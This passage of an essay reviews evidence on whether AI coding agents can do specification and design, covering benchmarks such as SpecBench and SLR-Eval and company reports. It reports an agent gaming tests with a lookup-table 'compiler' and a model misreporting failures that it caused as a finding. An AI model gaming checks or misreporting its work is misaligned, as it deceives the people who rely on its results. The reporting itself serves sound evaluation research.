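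The agents did not have to decide what gotree should do. Its developers had settled that years before, and the agents could run the program to see how it behaved in any case. In the payroll example, this would be like the firm handing over an old payroll program. The agent could enter a week with a paid holiday and see whether the payslip came to $920 or $880. Companies do replace old systems this way, but a new product has no earlier version to check.

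### Complete specifications and incoherent designs

Agents can also fail when nothing is missing from the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written specifications for 30 programs, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could also see tests that each checked one feature. The held-out tests, which agents could not see, combined these features but added no requirements. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked separately whether the program could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test required all three in one query.

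The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, so researchers could not use those tests to tell good programs from bad ones. Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers' software chose which version to improve next.

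Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size predicted the gap only loosely. The largest gap was 21 points among programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. In their clearest example, the agent produced a "compiler" that copied its answers from a 2,900-line table, which the agent had filled by running the visible test programs through a real compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software discarded that compiler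 because it selected versions by their scores on the visible tests.

Such tricks were rare, and most of the large gaps came from poor design. In the database program, the agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns existed after a join, so the features worked alone but could not be combined.

The same could happen with payroll. Suppose a worker on $20 an hour gets $4 more an hour at night, and under the specification, overtime at night pays one and a half times the full night rate, or $36. An agent might write one function that pays $30 for overtime and another that adds $4 for night work. Each function would pass its own tests, but the firm would pay $34 instead of $36.

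The agents had a complete specification and still failed at design, which supports the view that conceptual work is hard for AI. But the failure may be partly due to limits on what the agents could check. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, though it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Some agents therefore seem to have been able to produce a better design, but had no sign that they needed one.

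The agents in SpecBench also had much less time than those in MirrorCode. Each step had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a whole run usually took two to four hours. MirrorCode agents could run the original program to see how its features worked together. The SpecBench experiments used models from early 2026 or earlier, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

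### Questions that an agent has to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of SWE-bench Verified with underspecified problem reports. It tested whether agents detect that information is missing, ask useful questions and use the answers well. These abilities need separate tests because an agent that asks excellent questions once somebody points out a gap might never notice the gap by itself.

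In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents that could question the user performed up to 74% better than agents that could not. A 74% improvement would raise an agent's success rate from 20% of the tasks to about 35%. They also found critical gaps in how the leading models of the time handled missing information. The study dates from early 2025, so it is better evidence of how much asking questions can help than of how often today's agents ask them.

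Questions also take the user's time. An agent that asked about every conceivable case would make the user do the specification work they had hoped to avoid. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to improve the questions that agents ask about underspecified software tasks, partly to reduce this burden on users.

*Ambig-SWE*, however, started from adequate reports, so the missing details already existed. The agent had to get them from somebody who had the full specification.

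Omissions can also make a benchmark unfair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that in tasks drawn from open-source projects, the problem description, the merged code and the tests do not always match. The tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. An agent that has only the manager's sentence might pay $880 and fail a test that expects $920, although the sentence permits both. Perhaps the agent should have asked, but if the benchmark gives it nobody to ask, its failure is not evidence of poor reasoning.

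### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Project maintainers expect many things they don't write into a problem report or a test. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with readiness to merge on 18 tasks from projects in METR's first productivity trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge.

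Four of those 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken the maintainers. This additional checking and repair is v in the formula for the overall gain, and here it would use up a large part of the time saved.

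In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests from AI agents without being told who or what had written them. To measure how consistent the reviewers were, METR added 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this acceptance rate, METR found that about half of the agents' pull requests that passed the automated tests would not be merged.

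The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code ranged from bad style to breaking other parts of the program and failing to fix the reported problem. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure is an outdated measure of current ability. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems with code quality and project standards.

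If so, much of the gap comes from missing information rather than conceptual difficulty. A project may require every error message to name the file that caused it. An agent that breaks this rule fails to meet the project's full specification, but the rule is easy to follow, and a maintainer could state it in one line. The unwritten knowledge of experienced maintainers raised the same problem in METR's first trial.

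Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies maintainers' standards to newer models. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to build tasks from their own projects. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task. The requests are informal, and the grading criteria include requirements that a careful developer would infer from the existing code. For example, a report may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a similar part. The agent is supposed to fix both.

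Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Grok 4.7 was next, with 28.6%. Each score is a weighted total over the grading criteria, and a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero. Cognition contrasts its tasks with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the agent must write a faster version of part of a Python library. The task description specifies which values the new version must treat as equal, which functions it can omit and how much faster it has to run.

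Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1. Its lower score on the new version can't be attributed to unstated requirements alone, because the new tasks also need changes to 89% more lines of code on average and have 43% more essential criteria. The benchmark would be more informative about Brooks's distinction if Cognition also ran each task with every requirement written out. The increase in scores would measure how much having to infer requirements lowers the agents' performance.

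Inferring requirements from existing code is still part of specification. A programmer who sees that the payroll program always rounds in the worker's favour, and applies the same rule to night pay, has filled in a detail missing from the manager's request without asking anyone. The best agents evidently do some of this already, since they could hardly meet the maintainers' criteria otherwise.

### Finding flaws in a proposed design

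*SLR-Eval* tests whether agents can improve a specification before anyone writes the code. Large open-source projects ask contributors to submit a written proposal for any major change, which experienced members criticise in public. The benchmark contains 58 such proposals from seven projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and the programming language Rust. An agent receives the first draft, the project's code at that date and earlier proposals, and has to identify the draft's problems and suggest revisions. Several language models compare its answers with 1,726 criteria drawn from what the human reviewers had agreed.

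One proposal concerned Kubernetes, which distributes programs over many machines. Some jobs, such as training a large AI model, can run only when all their parts run at once. Suppose two jobs each need four graphics processors and only four are free. If the scheduler gives each job two, each waits for the two the other holds. The proposal was meant to prevent this, but it still assigned processors one at a time and held them while the rest of the job waited, so the same deadlock could occur. It also let each job have its own waiting time, although Kubernetes normally leaves control of shared resources to administrators.

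A programmer could have implemented the draft perfectly and still not solved the problem, so the flaw was in the essence of the software. Such mistakes tend to take a long time to fix. *SLR-Eval* cites research on failures in distributed systems in which design flaws took an average of 205 days to resolve, compared with 81 days for flaws in the code.

The best of 23 agents, using Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. All 23 agents failed the same 35.6% of the criteria. They did worst on scope, rationale and high-level design decisions, averaging 11.1%, although the reviewers had often raised such problems. These results are the most direct evidence that current agents are much weaker at specification and design than at coding from a specification.

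Each proposal drew an average of 94 comments from 15 reviewers, who had typically worked on the project for years. To score 1, an agent would have to match their collective judgment, and a single expert would probably miss many of the same points. Agents also got no credit for valid criticisms that no reviewer had made. But the discussions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would raise their scores.

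Even 0.447 is far from zero. An agent that finds a deadlock in a proposal has done essential work, and a team that fixes the draft before review saves its reviewers some time. *SLR-Eval* is therefore evidence that AI does some conceptual work, but that people still have to do much of it.

### Hard to conceive or hard to check

Mathematics gives a clearer example of conceptual work by AI. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Most researchers take NP-hard to mean that no efficient method exists.

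In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of a conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Inventing a construction means choosing concepts and the relations between them, which closely resembles what Brooks meant by design. An AI that could do only accidental work would have needed a person to supply the central idea. So conceptual difficulty alone can't explain why AI can do some tasks and not others.

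A defender of Brooks can point out that mathematics is much easier than software in other ways. Khot had stated the problem exactly, so nobody had to ask what he wanted. Of the four properties that Brooks thought made software hard, mathematics shares complexity but largely lacks conformity (a conjecture doesn't have to match a bank's file format) and changeability (users won't request changes to it). This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the claim about AI, because the difficulty that remains for people would then lie in finding out what users and institutions require rather than in conceptual work generally.

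Success in mathematics also does not carry over evenly to software, even where a computer can score both. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead distinguish verifiable tasks from open-ended ones, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. The usual explanation is the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when a computer can judge each attempt quickly, as it can with a proof or a program that has tests. Newsroom America notes that the method is less suited to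 work such as picking a new line of research, where nobody can define success exactly or confirm it quickly.

The two explanations predict the same results for many tasks. Distinguishing them requires some tasks that are hard to conceive but easy to check, and others for which the reverse is true.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Less conceptual difficulty | Fixing a clearly described bug: 97% on SWE-bench Verified | Drawing a clear chart in a house style: a cluttered result from Fable 5.1 |
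| More conceptual difficulty | Proving the Unique Games Conjecture: solved | Reviewing system designs: 0.447 out of 1 |

AI managed the proof and failed at the chart. If conceptual difficulty were the obstacle, it should have done the reverse, so the result favours Kapoor and colleagues' distinction. But these are only four examples, and a graphic designer might reasonably object that a good chart takes a lot of thought.

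The chart comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to its employees. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models.

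Hong and colleagues had already dropped one basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so models can succeed at tasks that are difficult to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round of tests, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees. Similarly, METR's November update reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. None of these tasks is ordinary software development.

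SpecBench fits this line only if "checkable" means that the agent can check its solution while working. A computer could score every program, yet agents did badly on the held-out tests. While working, they could check their programs only against the single-feature tests, which the programs passed. Whether an agent can find out that its solution is wrong before it finishes may therefore matter more than whether the task has an objective score.

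People can also make an open-ended task easier to check. The developers who built FrontierCode did this by writing down what they would accept. METR pointed out in 2025 that if language models can reliably grade subjective work, companies could use those grades in training. Models might then improve quickly at design and documentation, even though the work itself had become no easier.

But somebody has to write the criteria first, which is a kind of specification. A payroll program becomes easy to check only once the firm has settled the holiday rule. The two distinctions, between essential and accidental difficulty and between open-ended and checkable tasks, therefore agree on much of the work of deciding what to build. They differ mainly on design towards an exact goal. Brooks counted such design as essential, but the distinction based on checking implies that AI can increasingly take it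 over. MirrorCode and the mathematical proof support this second view, though SpecBench is a reason not to apply it too broadly.

### When an agent would be doing the specification

No agent can find out what a manager wants if the manager has not decided. A human analyst can't make that decision either, yet the firm would still say the analyst had specified the payroll program. Agents should have to meet the same standard, so this limit doesn't show that they can't specify software.

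A fair test would include several kinds of missing information. Suppose an agent receives the manager's sentence about overtime, the employment contract and the existing program, and can send messages to the payroll office. The contract states how to treat sick leave, a clerk knows that the bank rejects negative payments, and nobody has yet decided how to treat paid holidays. The agent should look up the sick leave rule without asking anyone, ask the clerk about the bank, and ask the manager about holidays, explaining that the choice makes a difference of $40 for a worker with a 36-hour week and one holiday.

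The scoring should penalise agents for guessing when the contract leaves something undecided and for asking questions it already answers. Some tasks should have no gaps, because otherwise an agent could score well by asking about everything. Human analysts should attempt the same tasks, so researchers can compare how many gaps agents and analysts miss and how many minutes of other people's time each uses.

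FrontierCode tests whether agents can infer requirements from a project, *Ambig-SWE* tests whether they can get details from a user, and *SLR-Eval* tests whether they can find flaws in a plan. All three benchmarks compare the agent's work with answers that people had already settled. To test work with an undecided user, researchers would need users with real decisions to make, and would have to return some weeks later to see whether those decisions still seemed right. Brooks thought that clients could not fully specify a program before using some version of it, so a rule that the manager approves on Monday may turn out to be wrong on the first payday.

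## Company reports, surveys and case studies

The companies that build the strongest coding assistants also use them on their own software. Their internal records can include details that public repositories leave out, such as who set a task's goal. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published figures on their own work that at first sight conflict.

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's share prospectus, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Between July and September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's September 2026 post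 on measuring the pace of AI development puts the February share at under 1%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and the lab credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

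### Code written, work led and progress made

These figures can all be true at once. Suppose the payroll firm's engineers used to write 1,000 lines of code a week. Agents now write 9,500 lines a week and the engineers write 500, so AI writes 95% of the code and the total has risen tenfold. In two of the firm's eight projects, an agent plans and carries out the steps under an engineer's supervision, so AI leads 25% of the work. But the firm and the trade union still agree on only one new pay rule a month, so the payroll office doesn't get new rules any sooner.

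The two companies are closer to agreement than they first appear.

| What the company measured | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Code that AI wrote | Over 90% of contributions in September | Most production code |
| People's part in the work | Claude led 26% of research and development in August, under supervision | People steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |
| Pace of AI progress | Faster because of AI, but less than twice as fast in August | No significant speed-up |

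If an engineer tells an agent which holidays count towards the 40 hours and the agent writes every line, Anthropic would count the code as written by Claude, while Google would count the change among the 88% that a person steered.

The 26% corresponds to level AL4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, according to iProfesional's *Claude participa en el 26% del desarrollo de nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may give too much credit to whoever did most of the typing. The share can also jump when many tasks move just past the boundary between two levels.

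Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much the extra code adds to a researcher's total output. If researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the square-root rule from METR's earlier work gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. Not all of Kwa's colleagues share his conclusion.

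For an eightfold rise in code, the answer hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. It is 2.75 when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and 2.91 when σ is 2. If extra code is of little use by itself, people spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must code more than eight times as fast, and they can spend the freed hours on the rest of the job.

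A lab's progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that progress rises with the 0.55th power of researchers' output. By that estimate, a lab with eight times as much code and a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output would progress about 1.8 times as fast if its computing power stayed the same.

The later figure of 45 is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account of its progress. With this figure, Kwa's equations give between 3.7 times the output (σ = 0.5) and about 12 times (σ = 2), which would make progress two to four times as fast. The lower estimate also requires people to code about 550 times as fast as in 2024. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The most likely explanation is that much of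 the new code is worth less per line than the old. The two figures may also count different things, since the June figure covers merged code and the prospectus refers to code contributed.

Kwa gives reasons to discount even the eightfold rise. AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, the developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and researchers' output then rises only about twofold. People also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have generated a diagram of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. His central estimate for Anthropic is a factor of about 2.5.

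He assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the other half of the job just 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. We therefore can't tell from code volume alone whether AI has begun to do conceptual work. Slow progress at an AI lab is also weak evidence that essential difficulty is the obstacle, because researchers may be waiting for experiments to run on scarce processors.

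*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports on an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been referring to work that came after the October report. AI could also have contributed a great deal while the trend looked steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed.

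Both companies sell the tools they describe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads AI that builds better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so the company benefits if its figures impress investors. Anthropic's safety policy may create the opposite incentive, because it sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI, and a lab that wants to stay below such a threshold has a reason to prefer low estimates of its own acceleration. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it could reach this threshold imminently, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

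The code counts are probably the most reliable of these figures, though Anthropic admits to gaps in how it attributes lines to Claude. Neither company has a comparison group, so nobody knows what the same engineers would have built in 2026 without AI.

### What Anthropic's staff hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and examined how its staff used Claude Code (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). People said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. Both figures were two to three times as high as before.

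The most common uses were fixing errors in code and learning about the codebase. Finding an error can be accidental or conceptual work, depending on the error's cause. Learning about the codebase is closer to what Naur called building a theory of the program, so engineers were already using AI for part of the conceptual work. In the Anthropic survey that Hua cites, staff mostly delegated low-risk tasks that were easy to check, so they presumably did more of the risky or hard-to-check work themselves.

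By mid-2026 Anthropic's staff were giving Claude less clearly defined problems. Anthropic compares the change to an employee's career. Junior engineers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. More experienced engineers receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems the team should work on. Anthropic says Claude can now work out how to solve an underspecified engineering problem but remains much weaker than people at choosing goals.

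In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of Claude Code sessions in which the problem had no clear specification and the engineer was unsure what the answer would look like. That was 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

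Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded without corrections, and it could miss a wrong assumption that the user had also missed. The example also shows that "no clear specification" has more than one meaning. The engineer did not know what caused the crashes but knew exactly what the result should be, which was that the jobs would run. The payroll manager's sentence about overtime does not fully specify the desired result.

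Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. The judge, a Claude model that could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model available in November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model available in April 2026, the figure was 64%. This test favored the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose poorly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

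Some of the work that Claude did would not have happened otherwise. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The errors evidently mattered, but nobody had thought that fixing them was worth four years of an engineer's time. Luu had objected that Brooks's calculation leaves out such tasks.

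At Anthropic, too, human review of code has become a bottleneck, so Claude also reviews every proposed change. The company estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This saves people some checking, but they still have to find the bugs Claude misses.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with the Mythos Preview model compared with working without AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was around four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR advised the company to frame its survey questions better, ask more people and offer finer choices of answer.

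### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran its own, more detailed survey between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people with AI take on quick tasks that are worth little.

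METR asked about value in several ways to check the answers against each other. It asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked about the fraction of the value. Someone who would have needed two months should answer one half, but the answers often didn't match in this way. METR still judged most people's answers broadly consistent and removed only 3% of respondents for poor data. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In METR's first trial, developers felt faster but worked more slowly.

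METR looked more closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.

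The sample may also favour enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, compared with a far higher share of its staff and their contacts. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who used AI more reported larger gains. They may benefit more, or people who believe in AI may both use it more and rate it more highly.

Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on their memory of a year earlier. METR would like to survey the same people again to see whether their forecasts match what they later report. It also suggests taking AI away from some randomly chosen people for a month to see what they would accept in exchange. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's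 salary to keep access, but the question was hypothetical.

Surveys like this can show what people use AI for and whether their answers to the same question change over time. They can't reliably establish how much work would have been done without AI, because respondents have to imagine it. METR asked people how they divide their working time among activities and how much they use AI for each, but it has not fully analysed the answers. These may be the most useful answers for Brooks's distinction, because they could show whether respondents who use AI heavily for coding also use it for specification and design.

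### Who did the specification and design

Case studies can describe the division of labour in detail, though usually for a project that went well. Google engineers wanted to know how Gemini 4 Argon would handle a large existing program, so they let it run unattended for 11 hours on a framework for building AI agents. The framework has about 205,000 lines of Python and nearly 17,000 tests. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) reports that the model reduced the time to prepare long sessions in memory by about 40% and made the framework's first import 21% faster.

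The engineers supplied the goal and a set of rules, and the model had to find the causes of slowness, which were often far from where the symptoms appeared. The engineers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. The model did some design work but hardly any specification, because an optimisation should preserve the program's behaviour, which the existing code and tests already defined. Google published the case to accompany the model's launch, so it had a strong incentive to choose a successful run.

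In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a research project with a similar division. It had given a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far the strong model's performance rose from the weak supervisor's level towards the level it would reach with correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents could try many designs because they had an exact score to aim at. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

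At Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, AI also helped to write the specification. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer used four AI agents to build five features of a digital signature service between August and September 2025. The bank had planned the project for a team of four. The service had to work with older systems and comply with banking regulations, so it was brownfield work, unlike many AI demonstrations.

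The engineer gave a product agent documents about the business, and the agent helped break the features down into smaller requirements. Another agent read nine code repositories and drafted the specifications, which the engineer checked. The engineer then reviewed each piece of code that Copilot produced for the business rules. The agent Devin wrote the routine parts, such as connections between systems, without supervision. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code at the first review without changing its structure. People outside the project still tested the finished features, and an accessibility specialist had to approve each one.

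AI drafted much of the specification, but the draft's quality depended on the knowledge of the engineer, who had worked at the bank for four years. Vague specifications produced unusable code whichever tool wrote it, and the most common problem was an older system whose behaviour nobody had documented. When the specification left out a rule that such a system followed, the new code broke the rule, and fixing the code took longer than writing a fuller specification would have. As in the payroll example, where the bank rejects negative payments, the rule existed, but the agents could not find it in the files they had.

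The gain in speed is hard to measure. The engineer finished in nine weeks instead of the planned 18. But a four-person team at the bank usually completed four or five features in 12 weeks, so five features would normally have taken 12 to 15 weeks. By that standard, the project took 25% to 40% less time and required nine engineer-weeks of work instead of 48 to 60. The paper also reports that effort per unit of complexity fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2 and calls this a 51% reduction, although those numbers give 75%. Elsewhere, it gives 2.2 as the number of complexity units completed per hour. The engineer took part in the research and collected the data, which is another reason for caution.

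Even working time, which fell by less than calendar time, dropped to less than a fifth. If coding were only half the work, faster coding alone could at most halve it. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the saving in calendar time to simpler coordination. One person with agents could settle in minutes a question that used to wait days for specialists to meet. Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that communication takes up more of a team's time as the team grows. An assistant that allows a smaller team can therefore save a lot of time without making the coding or the conceptual work itself any easier.

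Staffing a project with one engineer also means that only one person knows what a whole team would have known. Vilas Boas and colleagues recommend two engineers, with part-time help from a product specialist early on, so that the project can survive if somebody leaves. In Naur's terms, the program would otherwise die when its only engineer resigned, unless the specifications were good enough for a successor to recover the program's theory. Two engineers might also notice more gaps in a specification, but the bank has not tested this arrangement.

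*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* presents a similar division of labour as the future of the whole profession. People would specify the outcome they want, the constraints and the evidence they would accept, and agents would write, test and repair the code within those limits. The paper analyses research papers and public talks, interviews, essays and posts by well-known figures such as Andrej Karpathy, Andrew Ng and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, but includes no new interviews. These figures were selected for the range of their views, and the paper treats their statements as interpretation, not as proof that AI works as they describe. Some of them also build or sell the tools. Their agreement that specification matters more now is evidence of how influential people see the change, but it doesn't measure how many hours developers spend on specification.

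Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. The more people knew about the subject of the task, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Over the period, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, and the estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25%.

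This division between "what" and "how" differs from Brooks's division between essential and accidental difficulty. If the payroll manager asks for payslips that print quickly, and Claude decides to store a running total of each worker's pay, Anthropic would presumably count that as a decision about how to do the task, but for Brooks it is essential design work. So people can make most of the planning decisions in these sessions while Claude does a considerable part of the conceptual work.
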